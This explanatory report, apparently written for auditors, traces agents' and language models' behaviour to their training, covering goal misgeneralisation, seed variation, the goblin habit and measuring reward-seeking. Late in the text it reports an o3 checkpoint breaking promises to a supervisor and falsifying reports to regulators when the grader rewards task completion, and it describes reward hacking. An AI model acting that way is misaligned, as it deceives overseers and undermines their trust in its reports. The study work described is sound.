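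An auditor of a maze agent could try applying Rawat and colleagues' score to actions instead of tokens. The auditor would probably need many more states, because a choice among four directions carries much less information than a page of reasoning. A correct match would identify only the teacher, so the auditor would still have to find out how that teacher was trained.

### What to ask the developer for

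An auditor who suspects distillation should ask for:

- **The teacher, or permission to query it.** Running the same mirrored tests on both agents shows whether the student's weakness was already there.
- **The states used for distillation.** The developer should say whether the teacher or the student generated the runs, where they started, and whether anyone filtered them or added mirrored copies.
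- **The student's starting weights.** These provide a reference for identifying the teacher, and show whether the two models shared a starting point.
- **The loss and temperature.** They affect how much of an arbitrary preference the student copies.
- **The teacher's training history.** This should include any earlier teacher it learned from.
- **A copy of the student from just after distillation.** Czarnecki and colleagues note that distillation is typically the first step in a longer training procedure, so later reinforcement learning may have added asymmetries of its own.

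If the developer will provide only one of these, query access to the teacher is probably the most useful. The auditor can test the teacher in the neglected region, then distil several new students from it, some on the teacher's ordinary runs and some on states from both sides. If only the first group fails on the right, the choice of data is enough to explain the weakness. If both groups and the teacher fail there, the auditor should look for the cause in the teacher's own training.

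## Testing whether training settled the agent's goals

An agent can succeed in every situation an auditor tries and still be pursuing the wrong goal. If the designer of the T-maze rewards only reaching the lamp, and the lamp is always on the left in training, an agent that always goes left will look as successful as one that seeks the lamp, until someone moves the lamp.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this kind of failure *goal misgeneralisation*. The agent keeps its skills in a new environment but earns little reward there, because it acts as if it were pursuing a different reward. (If it blundered about instead, that would be a failure of competence.)

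They demonstrated this in CoinRun, a video game in which a character must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and in training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. The reward was correct throughout, so an auditor who checked only the reward function would have found nothing wrong.

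### When two goals agree in training

A *level* is one instance of an environment, such as a particular maze. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, define when training on a level can correct an agent that pursues a rival goal R̃ instead of the intended goal R. Let V_R(π, θ) be the average return of policy π on level θ under goal R. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the rival goal is also best for the intended one:

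argmax_π V_R̃(π, θ) ⊆ argmax_π V_R(π, θ)

A level is *distinguishing* if some policy that is best for the rival goal gets an intended return more than a chosen amount C below the best possible. Suppose the intended goal is "go to the lamp" and the rival goal is "go left". When the lamp is on the left, both goals lead to the same behaviour, so the level is non-distinguishing. When the lamp is on the right, an agent that goes left gets no reward, so the level is distinguishing.

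If no training level distinguishes the intended goal from a rival goal, rewards alone can't rule out the rival. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a version of this for highly capable agents. It assumes that two goals have the same best policies in every training situation but conflict badly elsewhere, and that training may produce any capable agent that does well in the training situations. Under these assumptions, training may produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal.

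A few distinguishing levels may not be enough to prevent this. If their share of training, α, is 0.0001 and the developer trains on 100,000 mazes, about ten mazes have the lamp on the right. An agent that always goes left fails only in those ten, so it succeeds 99.99 percent of the time. Most developers would stop training well before they noticed the difference. With α = 0.00001, a random set of 100,000 mazes contains one distinguishing maze on average, and about 37 percent of such sets contain none.

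Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version. They assume that returns run from 0 to 1 and that training stops at some policy whose average return is within ε of the best. If the share α of training levels that are distinguishing is at most ε, training may stop at a policy that pursues the rival goal perfectly. Such a policy loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each of the others, so its average loss in training is at most α. If a share β of the levels it meets after training are distinguishing, its average return there can fall short of the best by more than βC. The theorem shows only that training could produce such an agent, and experiments are needed to find out how often it does.

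### How many distinguishing levels training needs

Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents in three grid-worlds, each with a mouse in a maze. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.00001 to 0.1, with 0 and 1 for comparison, and then tested the agents on distinguishing levels. The last column gives the approximate share at which ordinary training, which samples levels at random, began to produce agents that pursued the intended goal.

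| Environment | Intended goal | Rival goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10% |

When a smaller share of training levels distinguished the two goals, the agents still did well on levels that didn't distinguish them, but did well at the rival goal on levels that did. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that randomly placing the coin in 2 percent of training levels greatly reduced how often the agent missed it.

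If a mouse trained in the ordinary way ignores cheese outside the corner, an auditor can infer from these figures that distinguishing levels probably made up less than 10 percent of its training, but can't tell 1 percent from none. The threshold could be quite different on another task.

The training method also affects whether training settles the agent's goal. *Regret* is the difference between the best possible return on a level and the agent's own return. Some methods store levels where the agent's regret is high and train on them more often. An agent that pursues the rival goal has high regret on distinguishing levels, so these methods train it on more of them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if training brings the agent's worst-case regret within ε of the minimum, its average return on any mixture of levels is within ε of the best.

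In the experiments, these methods usually needed fewer distinguishing levels than ordinary training. In Cheese in the Corner, all of them succeeded when 1 percent of levels were distinguishing. The most advanced method also edited stored levels to create similar ones. When the researchers gave it the exact regret, it succeeded in all three environments at every share of distinguishing levels above zero. In practice, developers have to estimate regret, for example from the highest return the agent has achieved on a level. With that estimate, the same method did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests, where the agent rarely achieved a high return on distinguishing levels by luck.

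An auditor who requests training logs should therefore ask which levels the agent actually trained on, because a description of the level generator could greatly understate how often the agent met distinguishing levels.

Goal misgeneralisation can also be partial. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested agents on 122 copies of one maze that differed only in where the cheese was. As the share of distinguishing levels in training rose, the agents reached the cheese in more of these positions. An auditor could map where a finished agent succeeds and fails in the same way, without knowing anything about its training.

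### A mouse drawn to one corner

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) provides the most detailed evidence on whether an agent's choices reveal where its rewards used to be. The researchers wanted to understand a network's goals and learn to steer them, and they knew how it had been trained.

Langosco and colleagues had trained the network to guide a mouse from the bottom left of a maze to a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always somewhere in the top-right 5-by-5 corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner.

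Mini and colleagues studied the *decision square*, where the paths to the cheese and the top-right corner separate. They ran the network in 10,000 mazes, then discarded those that had no decision square or had cheese in the training corner. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of the remaining 5,239 mazes, so someone who always guessed "cheese" would be right that often.

They tried eleven measurements of the maze as predictors and kept three whose effects were stable:

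- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

They combined these in a logistic regression,

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃

where p is the probability that the mouse reaches the cheese, the x's are the three distances, and the b's are coefficients fitted to the data. All three distances had negative coefficients, so the mouse was less likely to reach cheese that was farther away by any of these measures. On mazes held out of the fitting, the regression was right 82.4 percent of the time, which removes more than a third of the errors of always guessing "cheese".

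Most of the improvement came from the distance to the corner. Without it, accuracy fell to 75.9 percent, while dropping either of the other two lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point. The mouse's choices therefore still reflected where the cheese had been in training. The straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese had an effect even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps. An efficient agent would consider only the number of steps, so the mouse seems drawn to cheese that looks close.

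### Reading the size of the corner

Langosco and colleagues had trained 15 of these networks, one for each corner size from 1 by 1 to 15 by 15. The two trained with the smallest corners never pursued cheese outside the top-right 5-by-5 region. Mini and colleagues ran the same regression on each of the other 13, using about 550 mazes per network. If a wider spread of cheese in training weakens the pull of the corner, the first coefficient should shrink towards zero as corner size increases.

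| Corner size in training | Coefficient for distance from cheese to corner | Coefficient for steps to cheese |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1.94 | −0.68 |
| 4 | −1.44 | −0.28 |
| 5 | −1.28 | −0.35 |
| 6 | −1.36 | −1.61 |
| 7 | −1.67 | −1.09 |
| 8 | −1.83 | −0.76 |
| 9 | −1.94 | −0.93 |
| 10 | −2.08 | −1.05 |
| 11 | −1.21 | −1.10 |
| 12 | −1.73 | −0.86 |
| 13 | −2.29 | −1.00 |
| 14 | −1.39 | −0.74 |
| 15 | −1.73 | −0.66 |

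The pull of the corner appears at every size, but its strength shows no clear trend. The coefficient is strongest at size 13 and weakest at size 11. Across all 13 networks, the correlation between corner size and the strength of the pull is about 0.2, which is well within chance and, if anything, opposite to the expected direction. The regression therefore shows the direction of the training bias but not its extent.

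With one network per size, the effect of corner size can't be separated from the effect of the random seed. The fits are also noisy. For the size-5 network, the coefficients were −1.41 and −0.58 on the larger set of 5,239 mazes, compared with −1.28 and −0.35 in the table. Mini and colleagues trust the signs of the coefficients more than their magnitudes.

The agent's success rate is a simpler measure and may better indicate how widely the cheese was placed during training. Langosco and colleagues found that as they enlarged the corner region where cheese appeared in training, agents did better in mazes with cheese anywhere, although they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. Part of this improvement occurs simply because a larger region contains more of the test positions. An auditor could avoid this effect by plotting the success rate against distance from the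 corner.

The researchers also knew which corner to measure from. An auditor who didn't would have to try several places, and would find it hard to rule out other explanations. For all 13 networks, the mouse started at the bottom left and the favoured corner was the top right, the corner farthest from the start. The results therefore can't separate an attraction to the cheese's old location from a tendency to travel far.

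In a blind test, one team could train several networks with the cheese in each of the four corners and several more with the cheese anywhere, varying the start as well. Another team would receive the networks without labels and try to identify which of the five cheese placements each was trained on. Random guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. The test could also cover curricula by using the agents in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), some of which trained on one goal object and others on two in sequence. That study is about the reverse problem of predicting an agent's behaviour in unfamiliar situations from its training history.

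### Retraining with new seeds

A distinguishing level shows which goal an agent follows, but a copy trained with another random seed might follow a different one. An auditor can check this by retraining the agent with other seeds.

The method comes from D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on new data of the kind they trained on. Such models may behave differently on other data. Adapted to agents, the test has four steps:

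1. Train several new agents by the same procedure, changing only the seed.
2. Check that they do equally well on levels like those in training.
3. Put them all on the same distinguishing levels and record what each one does.
4. Compare the differences between agents with the differences in step 2 and with the noise in each agent's own behaviour.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers this way. On ordinary test images, their average accuracy was 75.9 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated images, the average was 19.7 percent, and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, about 24 times as large. A classifier's accuracy on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the distorted ones.

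The spread between models is more informative here than the drop in accuracy. If every copy had failed in the same way, the likely cause would be something systematic, such as misleading training data. When copies with equal training performance disagree, the training procedure has not determined the behaviour on which they differ. D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in ten models for detecting eye disease. The models differed only in the random starting weights for their final stage of training, yet they varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test set.

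### AlphaZero's reply to the Ruy Lopez

A single agent's preference can be very strong and still depend on the random seed used in training. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) compares four training runs of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. The comparison uses the Ruy Lopez, a standard opening in which White's third move brings out a bishop. Black's main replies are to develop a knight, which leads to the Berlin defence, or to attack the bishop with a pawn. The table gives the probability that each network assigned to these two replies before any search.

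| Training run | Knight move | Pawn move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 89.2% |
| 2 | 92.8% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| 4 | 7.7% | 85.8% |

The training runs split evenly between the two replies, which are about equally good according to chess theory. An auditor with only the second network might still reasonably conclude that AlphaZero rates the knight move much higher. Other features of training varied much less between runs. McGrath and colleagues tracked how human chess concepts emerged inside the network and found that they developed in very similar ways in a second run.

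All four networks have the same goal, which is to win. Their different replies resemble the choice at the T-maze junction, where both turns earn the same return. To find out whether training settled a goal, the auditor needs a situation where the candidate goals favour different outcomes.

### Yellow gems and green lines

Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to reach a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. In mazes where the line didn't block the way to the gem, the mouse chose the gem 89 percent of the time. It appeared to have learned to follow colour rather than shape.

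In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) retrained the agent 100 times in a smaller maze, changing only the seed. They measured competence by the number of steps an agent took to reach an object, which was about 4 for a trained agent and 96 for a random one. An agent heading for the yellow line ran over an invisible object by accident about 20 percent of the time, so they treated choosing an object 80 percent of the time as a full preference.

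Most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, though several competent agents had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line and others still chose the gem. Few agents became less competent.

The likely explanation is that the network receives each image as separate grids of red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line using either the red grid or the green one. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that agents relying on green choose the green line, while those relying on red choose the gem. On plain black backgrounds, agents choosing between a red and a green line split roughly evenly, and that preference accounted for 56 percent of the variation in how they chose between the yellow gem and the red line.

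The choice of test therefore matters as much as the number of seeds. An auditor who tried only the red line would have found that most agents agreed, and might have decided that training had settled on colour. But the agreement came partly from the background textures, which all the agents shared. When the backgrounds were made black, the results for the red and green lines became much more alike, probably because the textures had contained unequal amounts of the two colours. An auditor should vary incidental features such as background texture as well as the seed.

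A small number of retrainings can easily miss a rare behaviour. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 512 agents to reach a white line, and only one was both highly competent and strongly inclined to choose a white gem over a yellow line. At that rate, ten retrained agents would have about a 2 percent chance of including one like it. Even if a fifth of agents had a particular preference, ten retrainings would miss it about 11 percent of the time.

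### What agreement between seeds means

A preference that appears on every seed is unlikely to be due to chance in a single run, but it may still be an unintended effect of the training setup. In CoinRun, agents trained on several seeds consistently ran to the right, although the training rewards fitted "reach the coin" just as well. The network and learning algorithm evidently biased the agents towards running right. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents tend to learn an unintended goal when it is simpler than the intended one or provides more frequent feedback.

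Training can leave an agent's goal unsettled because the rewards don't favour one goal over another, or because the whole procedure doesn't reliably produce one goal. An auditor can check the first by examining the training levels and the second by retraining the agent. For CoinRun, the rewards left the goal open, but the procedure reliably produced one goal. For the green line and the yellow gem, the rewards also left the goal open, and the procedure didn't reliably produce either one.

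Disagreement between seeds is stronger evidence than agreement. D'Amour and colleagues describe their test as conservative, because a handful of seeds yields only a few of the models that training could produce. Retraining can also take a lot of computing time. One run took about 40 minutes of GPU time in the simplified maze and 40 hours in the original. Ramanauskas and Şimşek consider tests on this scale infeasible for the largest AI models.

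### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning remains ambiguous even with unlimited data. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out which rewards are consistent with each kind of data.

Some of the ambiguity is harmless. *Potential shaping* changes a reward R into

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

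where s′ is the next state and Φ assigns any number to each state, with zero for states that end the episode. In the T-maze with equal rewards at both ends and γ = 0.9, let Φ be 1 in the cell just left of the junction and 0 everywhere else. Entering that cell now pays 0.9 and leaving it costs 1. An agent that goes left from the junction earns

0.9 − 0.9 · 1 + 0.81 · 1 = 0.81

which is exactly what it earned before. The new reward appears to make that cell valuable, but the best policies are the same, and they stay the same if someone rearranges the maze. An auditor doesn't need to tell these two rewards apart.

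Ambiguity about places the agent never visits is more serious. Suppose an agent always behaves optimally, starts in the stem and always turns left. Suppose also that it would have divided its turns if the two rewards had been equal. If the left reward is 1, the auditor can conclude only that the right reward is below 1. It could be 0.9, 0.5 or −100. Starting the agent next to the right-hand end narrows this down. From there, going back to the left reward is worth about 0.66, so the agent should take a right reward of 0.9 but leave one of 0.5 and go left.

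Skalse and colleagues prove a stronger result for rewards that depend on the state an action leads to. Wherever actions have different effects in a new environment, a reward inferred from behaviour in the old one may be almost completely wrong, even if it explained that behaviour perfectly. They suggest combining data from several environments, so an auditor would test the agent in mazes with different layouts and rules of movement.

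These results assume that the agent acts optimally or makes mistakes in a known, regular way. Real agents often do neither, so an auditor inferring their goals also has to allow for that assumption being wrong.

### Does it help to talk about goals?

An auditor could record that the mouse goes to the top right in certain mazes without mentioning goals. A sceptic might say that calling the corner the mouse's "goal" adds nothing to this description and may suggest thoughts or desires that the network doesn't have.

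The word "goal" is useful if it helps predict behaviour in new situations. Langosco and colleagues turned this into a formal test by comparing two explanations of a recorded run: the agent is trying to reach some square on a grid, or it is following an arbitrary rule. They calculated how probable the run was under each explanation, averaging over all possible goals or rules.

They tried this on constructed examples in a small grid-world. When an agent walked to where the goal used to be, the run was about eight million times as probable under the first explanation. When an agent started somewhere new and got stuck, the test gave only a 7 percent probability that it was pursuing a goal. The method distinguished a wrong goal from a lack of competence, but it required a list of every possible goal. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that such a list is hard to write for a realistic task and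 the calculation soon becomes intractable.

Looking inside the network can provide further evidence. Mini and colleagues found eleven groups of internal units, called channels, that responded to the position of the cheese. They replaced the activity in these channels with activity recorded in another maze. This changed the mouse's most likely move at the decision square in 40 percent of mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place. In some mazes, raising just one of the 32,768 activations in the layer containing these channels sent the mouse to a chosen location. Assuming that the mouse is heading for the cheese therefore lets us predict what happens when someone alters the network, which we couldn't do from a list of its past routes.

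However, this control was incomplete, because the mouse was harder to steer to places far from its usual path to the top right. The researchers conclude that the network pursues several goals depending on the context, so it would be a mistake to look for one true goal.

The CoinRun agents had one part that chose actions and another that estimated future reward, and the two had learned different things. The estimates were highest beside the wall at the end of a level, and the coin made no noticeable difference to them. But when the researchers let the agent pass through that wall, it kept running right all 114 times it got that far. An auditor who read only the estimates would have expected it to stop at the wall.

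The yellow-line agents are even harder to describe in terms of goals. The colour grid an agent uses predicts more of its choices than the label "prefers colour" or "prefers shape", although both labels sound reasonable. An auditor should therefore treat a named goal as a hypothesis, and report which distinguishing levels the agent faced, what it did on each, and how often retrained agents did the same.

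## Tracing habits of language models back to their training

A maze agent usually starts training with roughly random behaviour, but a language model already has habits when it starts reinforcement learning. These come from *pretraining*, in which it learned to predict large amounts of text, and usually also from *supervised fine-tuning*, in which it learned to imitate example answers. An odd habit in the finished model could come from any of these three stages. OpenAI has published an unusually detailed account of how it traced one such habit to its source.

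### Goblins in ChatGPT

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175 percent and "gremlin" by 52 percent, according to *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026). The words appeared in metaphors, and the increase didn't look alarming at first. After a larger increase with GPT-5.4, OpenAI noticed where the mentions were concentrated.

ChatGPT let users choose a personality, which worked by adding a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions the model receives before the user's message. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of all mentions of goblins. The rate per response, relative to the rest of ChatGPT, was therefore

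(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

An average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions as an average response elsewhere. The mentions were concentrated in the one personality that OpenAI had specifically trained to be playful and nerdy. If the models had merely picked up a word that was becoming popular online, mentions should have risen under every personality, and Nerdy's share would have been much closer to 2.5 percent.

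This was a good reason to investigate the training, but it didn't prove that training was responsible. The Nerdy system prompt asked for playful language and told the model to enjoy the world's strangeness, so it might have led to some mentions of goblins without special training. People who choose a nerdy assistant may also talk more about fantasy games.

An outside auditor could test both explanations. Sending the same questions with and without the Nerdy prompt would remove any difference between users. Giving the same prompt to an older model would show how many goblins the prompt produces by itself. If the older model produced far fewer, something in the newer model's training must have changed, but the auditor still wouldn't know which stage or which reward was responsible.

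### What the training records added

OpenAI could look at the outputs the model had produced during reinforcement learning and their reward scores. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with other outputs for the same task. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2 percent of the datasets, it tended to give higher scores to the outputs that mentioned the creatures.

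That percentage counts datasets, so it doesn't measure the size of the advantage. The comparison also can't separate a reward for creatures from a reward for playful writing that happened to contain them. OpenAI could have tested this by replacing only the word "goblin" in each answer with a plainer word and scoring both versions.

Training applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. Yet as mentions rose in samples with the prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without it. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred to responses without the prompt.

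This also means that an auditor could misread the ratio of 78 to 1. Suppose that 7.8 percent of Nerdy samples and 0.1 percent of other samples mention a goblin before training, and that training triples both. The rates become 23.4 and 0.3 percent, and the ratio is still 78. It would then reflect the effect of the prompt, not how much training had strengthened the habit. OpenAI measured the ratio in public use and the rise in training samples, so the real numbers may not be related this simply. Still, a concentrated habit is a better guide to where to look than to how much training contributed.

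The habit also persisted in GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy personality but mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4. Developers often use a model's outputs to fine-tune later models, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, along with suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. An auditor who received only GPT-5.5 would have had no Nerdy responses to compare with the others, and so would have missed the clue that led OpenAI to the cause.

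An auditor who tested GPT-5.5 inside Codex might not have noticed its habit of mentioning goblins. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes the Codex system prompt, which included an instruction never to talk about such creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Auditors should therefore ask for the system prompt and, if possible, test the model without it.

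### How an unrewarded habit becomes common

A habit can spread during training even if no reward depends on it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with an equation that biologists use for natural selection. A *trait* is any measurable property of a model's answers. Let s be 1 if an answer mentions a goblin and 0 if it doesn't, and let ω be the factor by which one training update changes that answer's probability. The share of answers with the trait, T, then changes by

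ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

The covariance on the right is positive if answers with the trait gain probability on average. Suppose 1 percent of answers mention a goblin and an update makes each of them 10 percent more likely. The share rises to 1.1 percent, which is hard to notice. After 25 such updates, the share is 10.8 percent.

The equation holds whatever the reason for the gain. If good answers happen to contain goblins more often than bad ones, a reward for good answers will make goblins more common. Soubki and colleagues call this effect *trait hitchhiking*. They simulated it with 512 prompts, 16 possible answers to each, and a reward that depended only on quality. Traits became more common if they tended to accompany quality and rarer if they tended to accompany poor answers, while a trait that no answer showed could not change.

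Another experiment used a small language model trained on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a hint from the user. Only correct answers earned a reward. The trait was how strongly a wrong hint swayed the model. The sum of the estimated covariances over 100 updates closely matched the measured change in this trait.

These estimates require the model's probabilities before and after each update. An auditor with only the final model can measure T at the end of training, but many sequences of updates would lead to the same value. A given rate of goblins is equally consistent with a reward for goblins and with a reward for something correlated with them.

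Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a related framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework is meant to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, so that developers can address the cause.

The variety of the training may be one such pressure. Suppose a model has a trick that works in only one environment and a general strategy that works in every environment, and the trick starts out 100 times as likely as the strategy. Each update in an environment multiplies the odds of whatever works there by 1.01. If the model gets 800 updates in one environment, the trick stays 100 times as likely. If the developer instead spreads the 800 updates evenly over ten environments, each with its own trick, the odds of each trick grow by a factor of 2.2, because it gets only 80 updates. The odds of the general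 strategy grow with all 800 updates, by a factor of nearly 2,900, which makes it about 13 times as likely as any of the tricks.

One general strategy an agent can learn is to work out what the reward depends on and aim for that. *Physics of RL* finds, in a toy model, that enough variety in training can make this reasoning dominate even if it is very unlikely at the start. A habit that appears in many kinds of task is therefore poor evidence for any particular training environment. A habit confined to one kind of task is better evidence, though the goblins show that a habit rewarded in one condition can spread to others.

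### Comparing stages of one training run

During training, a *grader*, usually an automated process, scores the model's answers. A model might aim to satisfy the grader or to do what its users and developers want. Both aims lead to the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what those people want, just as "go left" and "go to the lamp" do while the lamp is on the left.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards, and they measure it by changing those beliefs:

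1. Generate thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, describing a world in which the grader rewards one style of code and the developer wants another.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents in which the two preferences are swapped.
3. Give both copies the same coding tasks. If R₁ is how often the first copy uses a given style when the grader favours it, and R₂ is how often the second uses it when the developer favours it, the result is ln(R₁/(1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂/(1 − R₂)).

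A positive result means that the model sides with the grader. The two parties' preferences must conflict. In early trials, the documents described only one party's wishes, and a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership adopted a certain style after reading that EU law required it, because it inferred that the leadership would want to comply. Stating the preferences in the prompt would be easier than fine-tuning, but a capable model might recognise the test.

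Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader. When the documents described conflicts between users and the developer, or between either of them and EU law, the results changed comparatively little over the run. So the later checkpoints hadn't simply become more responsive to documents about what anyone wanted.

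They then tested the model's honesty. It had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, but it could complete its task only by using that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise after learning from the documents what the grader rewards.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
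| Late | 87% | 9% |

The odds of breaking the promise were higher when the grader rewarded finishing the task, by a factor of about 2 for the early checkpoint and about 68 for the late one. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, gave a similar pattern.

An auditor with only the late checkpoint could discover that the model's honesty depends heavily on what it thinks is rewarded, but couldn't tell when that dependence began. Comparison with the early checkpoint shows that most of it developed during reinforcement learning. Since all the checkpoints come from one run, we don't know how much the result would vary with the random seed.

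The same paper gives an example of how a final measurement can mislead. Højmark and colleagues tested two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, and versions of both trained further in *reward hacking*, which here means cheating on tests to earn more reward. The table gives the average shift towards the grader's preferred style on short programming tasks.

| Model | Before reward-hacking training | After |
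|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

An auditor who saw only the 15 points for the altered Kimi and the 33 for the unaltered gpt-oss would probably suspect that gpt-oss had received the extra training. The effect of that training appears only when the auditor compares each model with its own starting point.

The starting point also mattered in another test. Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, the users or the developer, to check that the method could recover a known goal. It generally did, but the version trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader on three of four sets of tasks. One likely reason is that gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader. Compared with the original model, this version had moved towards users, as intended.

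### Does reinforcement learning add abilities or narrow them?

Finding out what a language model explored during reinforcement learning is harder than it is for a maze agent, because the model chooses what to try using habits from earlier training. Researchers disagree about how far exploration ever takes it beyond what it could already do. The dispute turns on a measure called *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then

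pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a model has a 5 percent chance of solving each of two problems. Reinforcement learning raises its chance on one to 90 percent and lowers its chance on the other to zero. With a single attempt at each problem, its average success rate rises from 5 to 45 percent. With 128 attempts at each, the original model almost certainly solves both problems at least once, while the trained model solves only one.

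Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern when they compared several language models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models solved more mathematics problems with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. Given 128 attempts at each problem in the Minerva benchmark, a model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more problems before reinforcement learning than after it. Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training makes a model more reliable at finding correct solutions it could already reach, but often shrinks the range of problems it can solve.

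With enough attempts, a model may reach the right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved in a set of school-level questions. Luck explains some of these successes but not most of them. The original and trained models had each solved 25 of the problems, and at least one solution was sound for 24 of the original model's and 23 of the trained model's. On a much harder competition, the corresponding figures were at least 5 of 7 and 4 of 6.

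A plausible cause of the narrowing is that the policy gradient barely reinforces rare actions. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), which studies how reinforcement learning can reduce a model to a few strategies, derives the same pattern for whole solutions. A common solution can therefore soon take up most of the probability.

However, the choice of training problems seems to matter. In the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues described earlier, further training on easy problems lowered the share of olympiad problems solved within 128 attempts, but training on hard ones raised it slightly. Reinforcement learning can also build an ability in steps. The language model that learned Pac-Man never won on the hardest stage before training, but won most of its games there after a curriculum that began with easier stages. Practice on small mazes evidently made successes on large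 ones common enough to reinforce.

The disagreement is partly about when a model counts as already able to do something. The Pac-Man model won none of 96 games, but its initial success rate could still have been as high as 3 percent. If the rate was one in a thousand, the model could already win in the sense of pass@k with k in the thousands, but hardly in any practical sense. Yue and colleagues tested only models of up to 32 billion parameters, after particular training runs. They call for longer training and more interaction with an environment, which they think might well produce new abilities. They also point out that agents trained to play games do discover new strategies.

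The main lesson for an auditor is that a finished model may fail on a problem it could once solve. The robot that failed in both the south and west rooms posed the same difficulty, but with a language model the auditor may be able to test an earlier copy.

### What comparison with the starting model adds

Suppose an auditor has the finished model and a copy from just before reinforcement learning, and counts how often each one shows some behaviour.

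| Before | After | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Often | Often | An earlier stage produced the behaviour |
| Rarely | Often | Reinforcement learning strengthened it |
| Often | Rarely | Training penalised it, or other behaviour crowded it out |
| Never observed | Never observed | Training had little chance to reward or penalise it |

Without the earlier copy, an auditor can't tell the last two rows apart. Both models in the last row may avoid the behaviour because it was rare in the pretraining text, in which case an auditor would be wrong to blame a badly designed reward. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues more generally that exploration determines which behaviours the reward ever evaluates. Pretraining largely determines a language model's exploration, at least at the beginning of reinforcement learning. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation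 effects on rl dynamics* describes the result as "rich-get-richer" dynamics.

An auditor who never observes a behaviour should be careful about concluding that the model never produces it. If a behaviour doesn't appear in 1,000 attempts, its true rate could still be about 0.3 percent. At that rate, a training run that samples eight answers to each of 10,000 prompts would produce it about 240 times, which is plenty for a reward to strengthen or weaken it.

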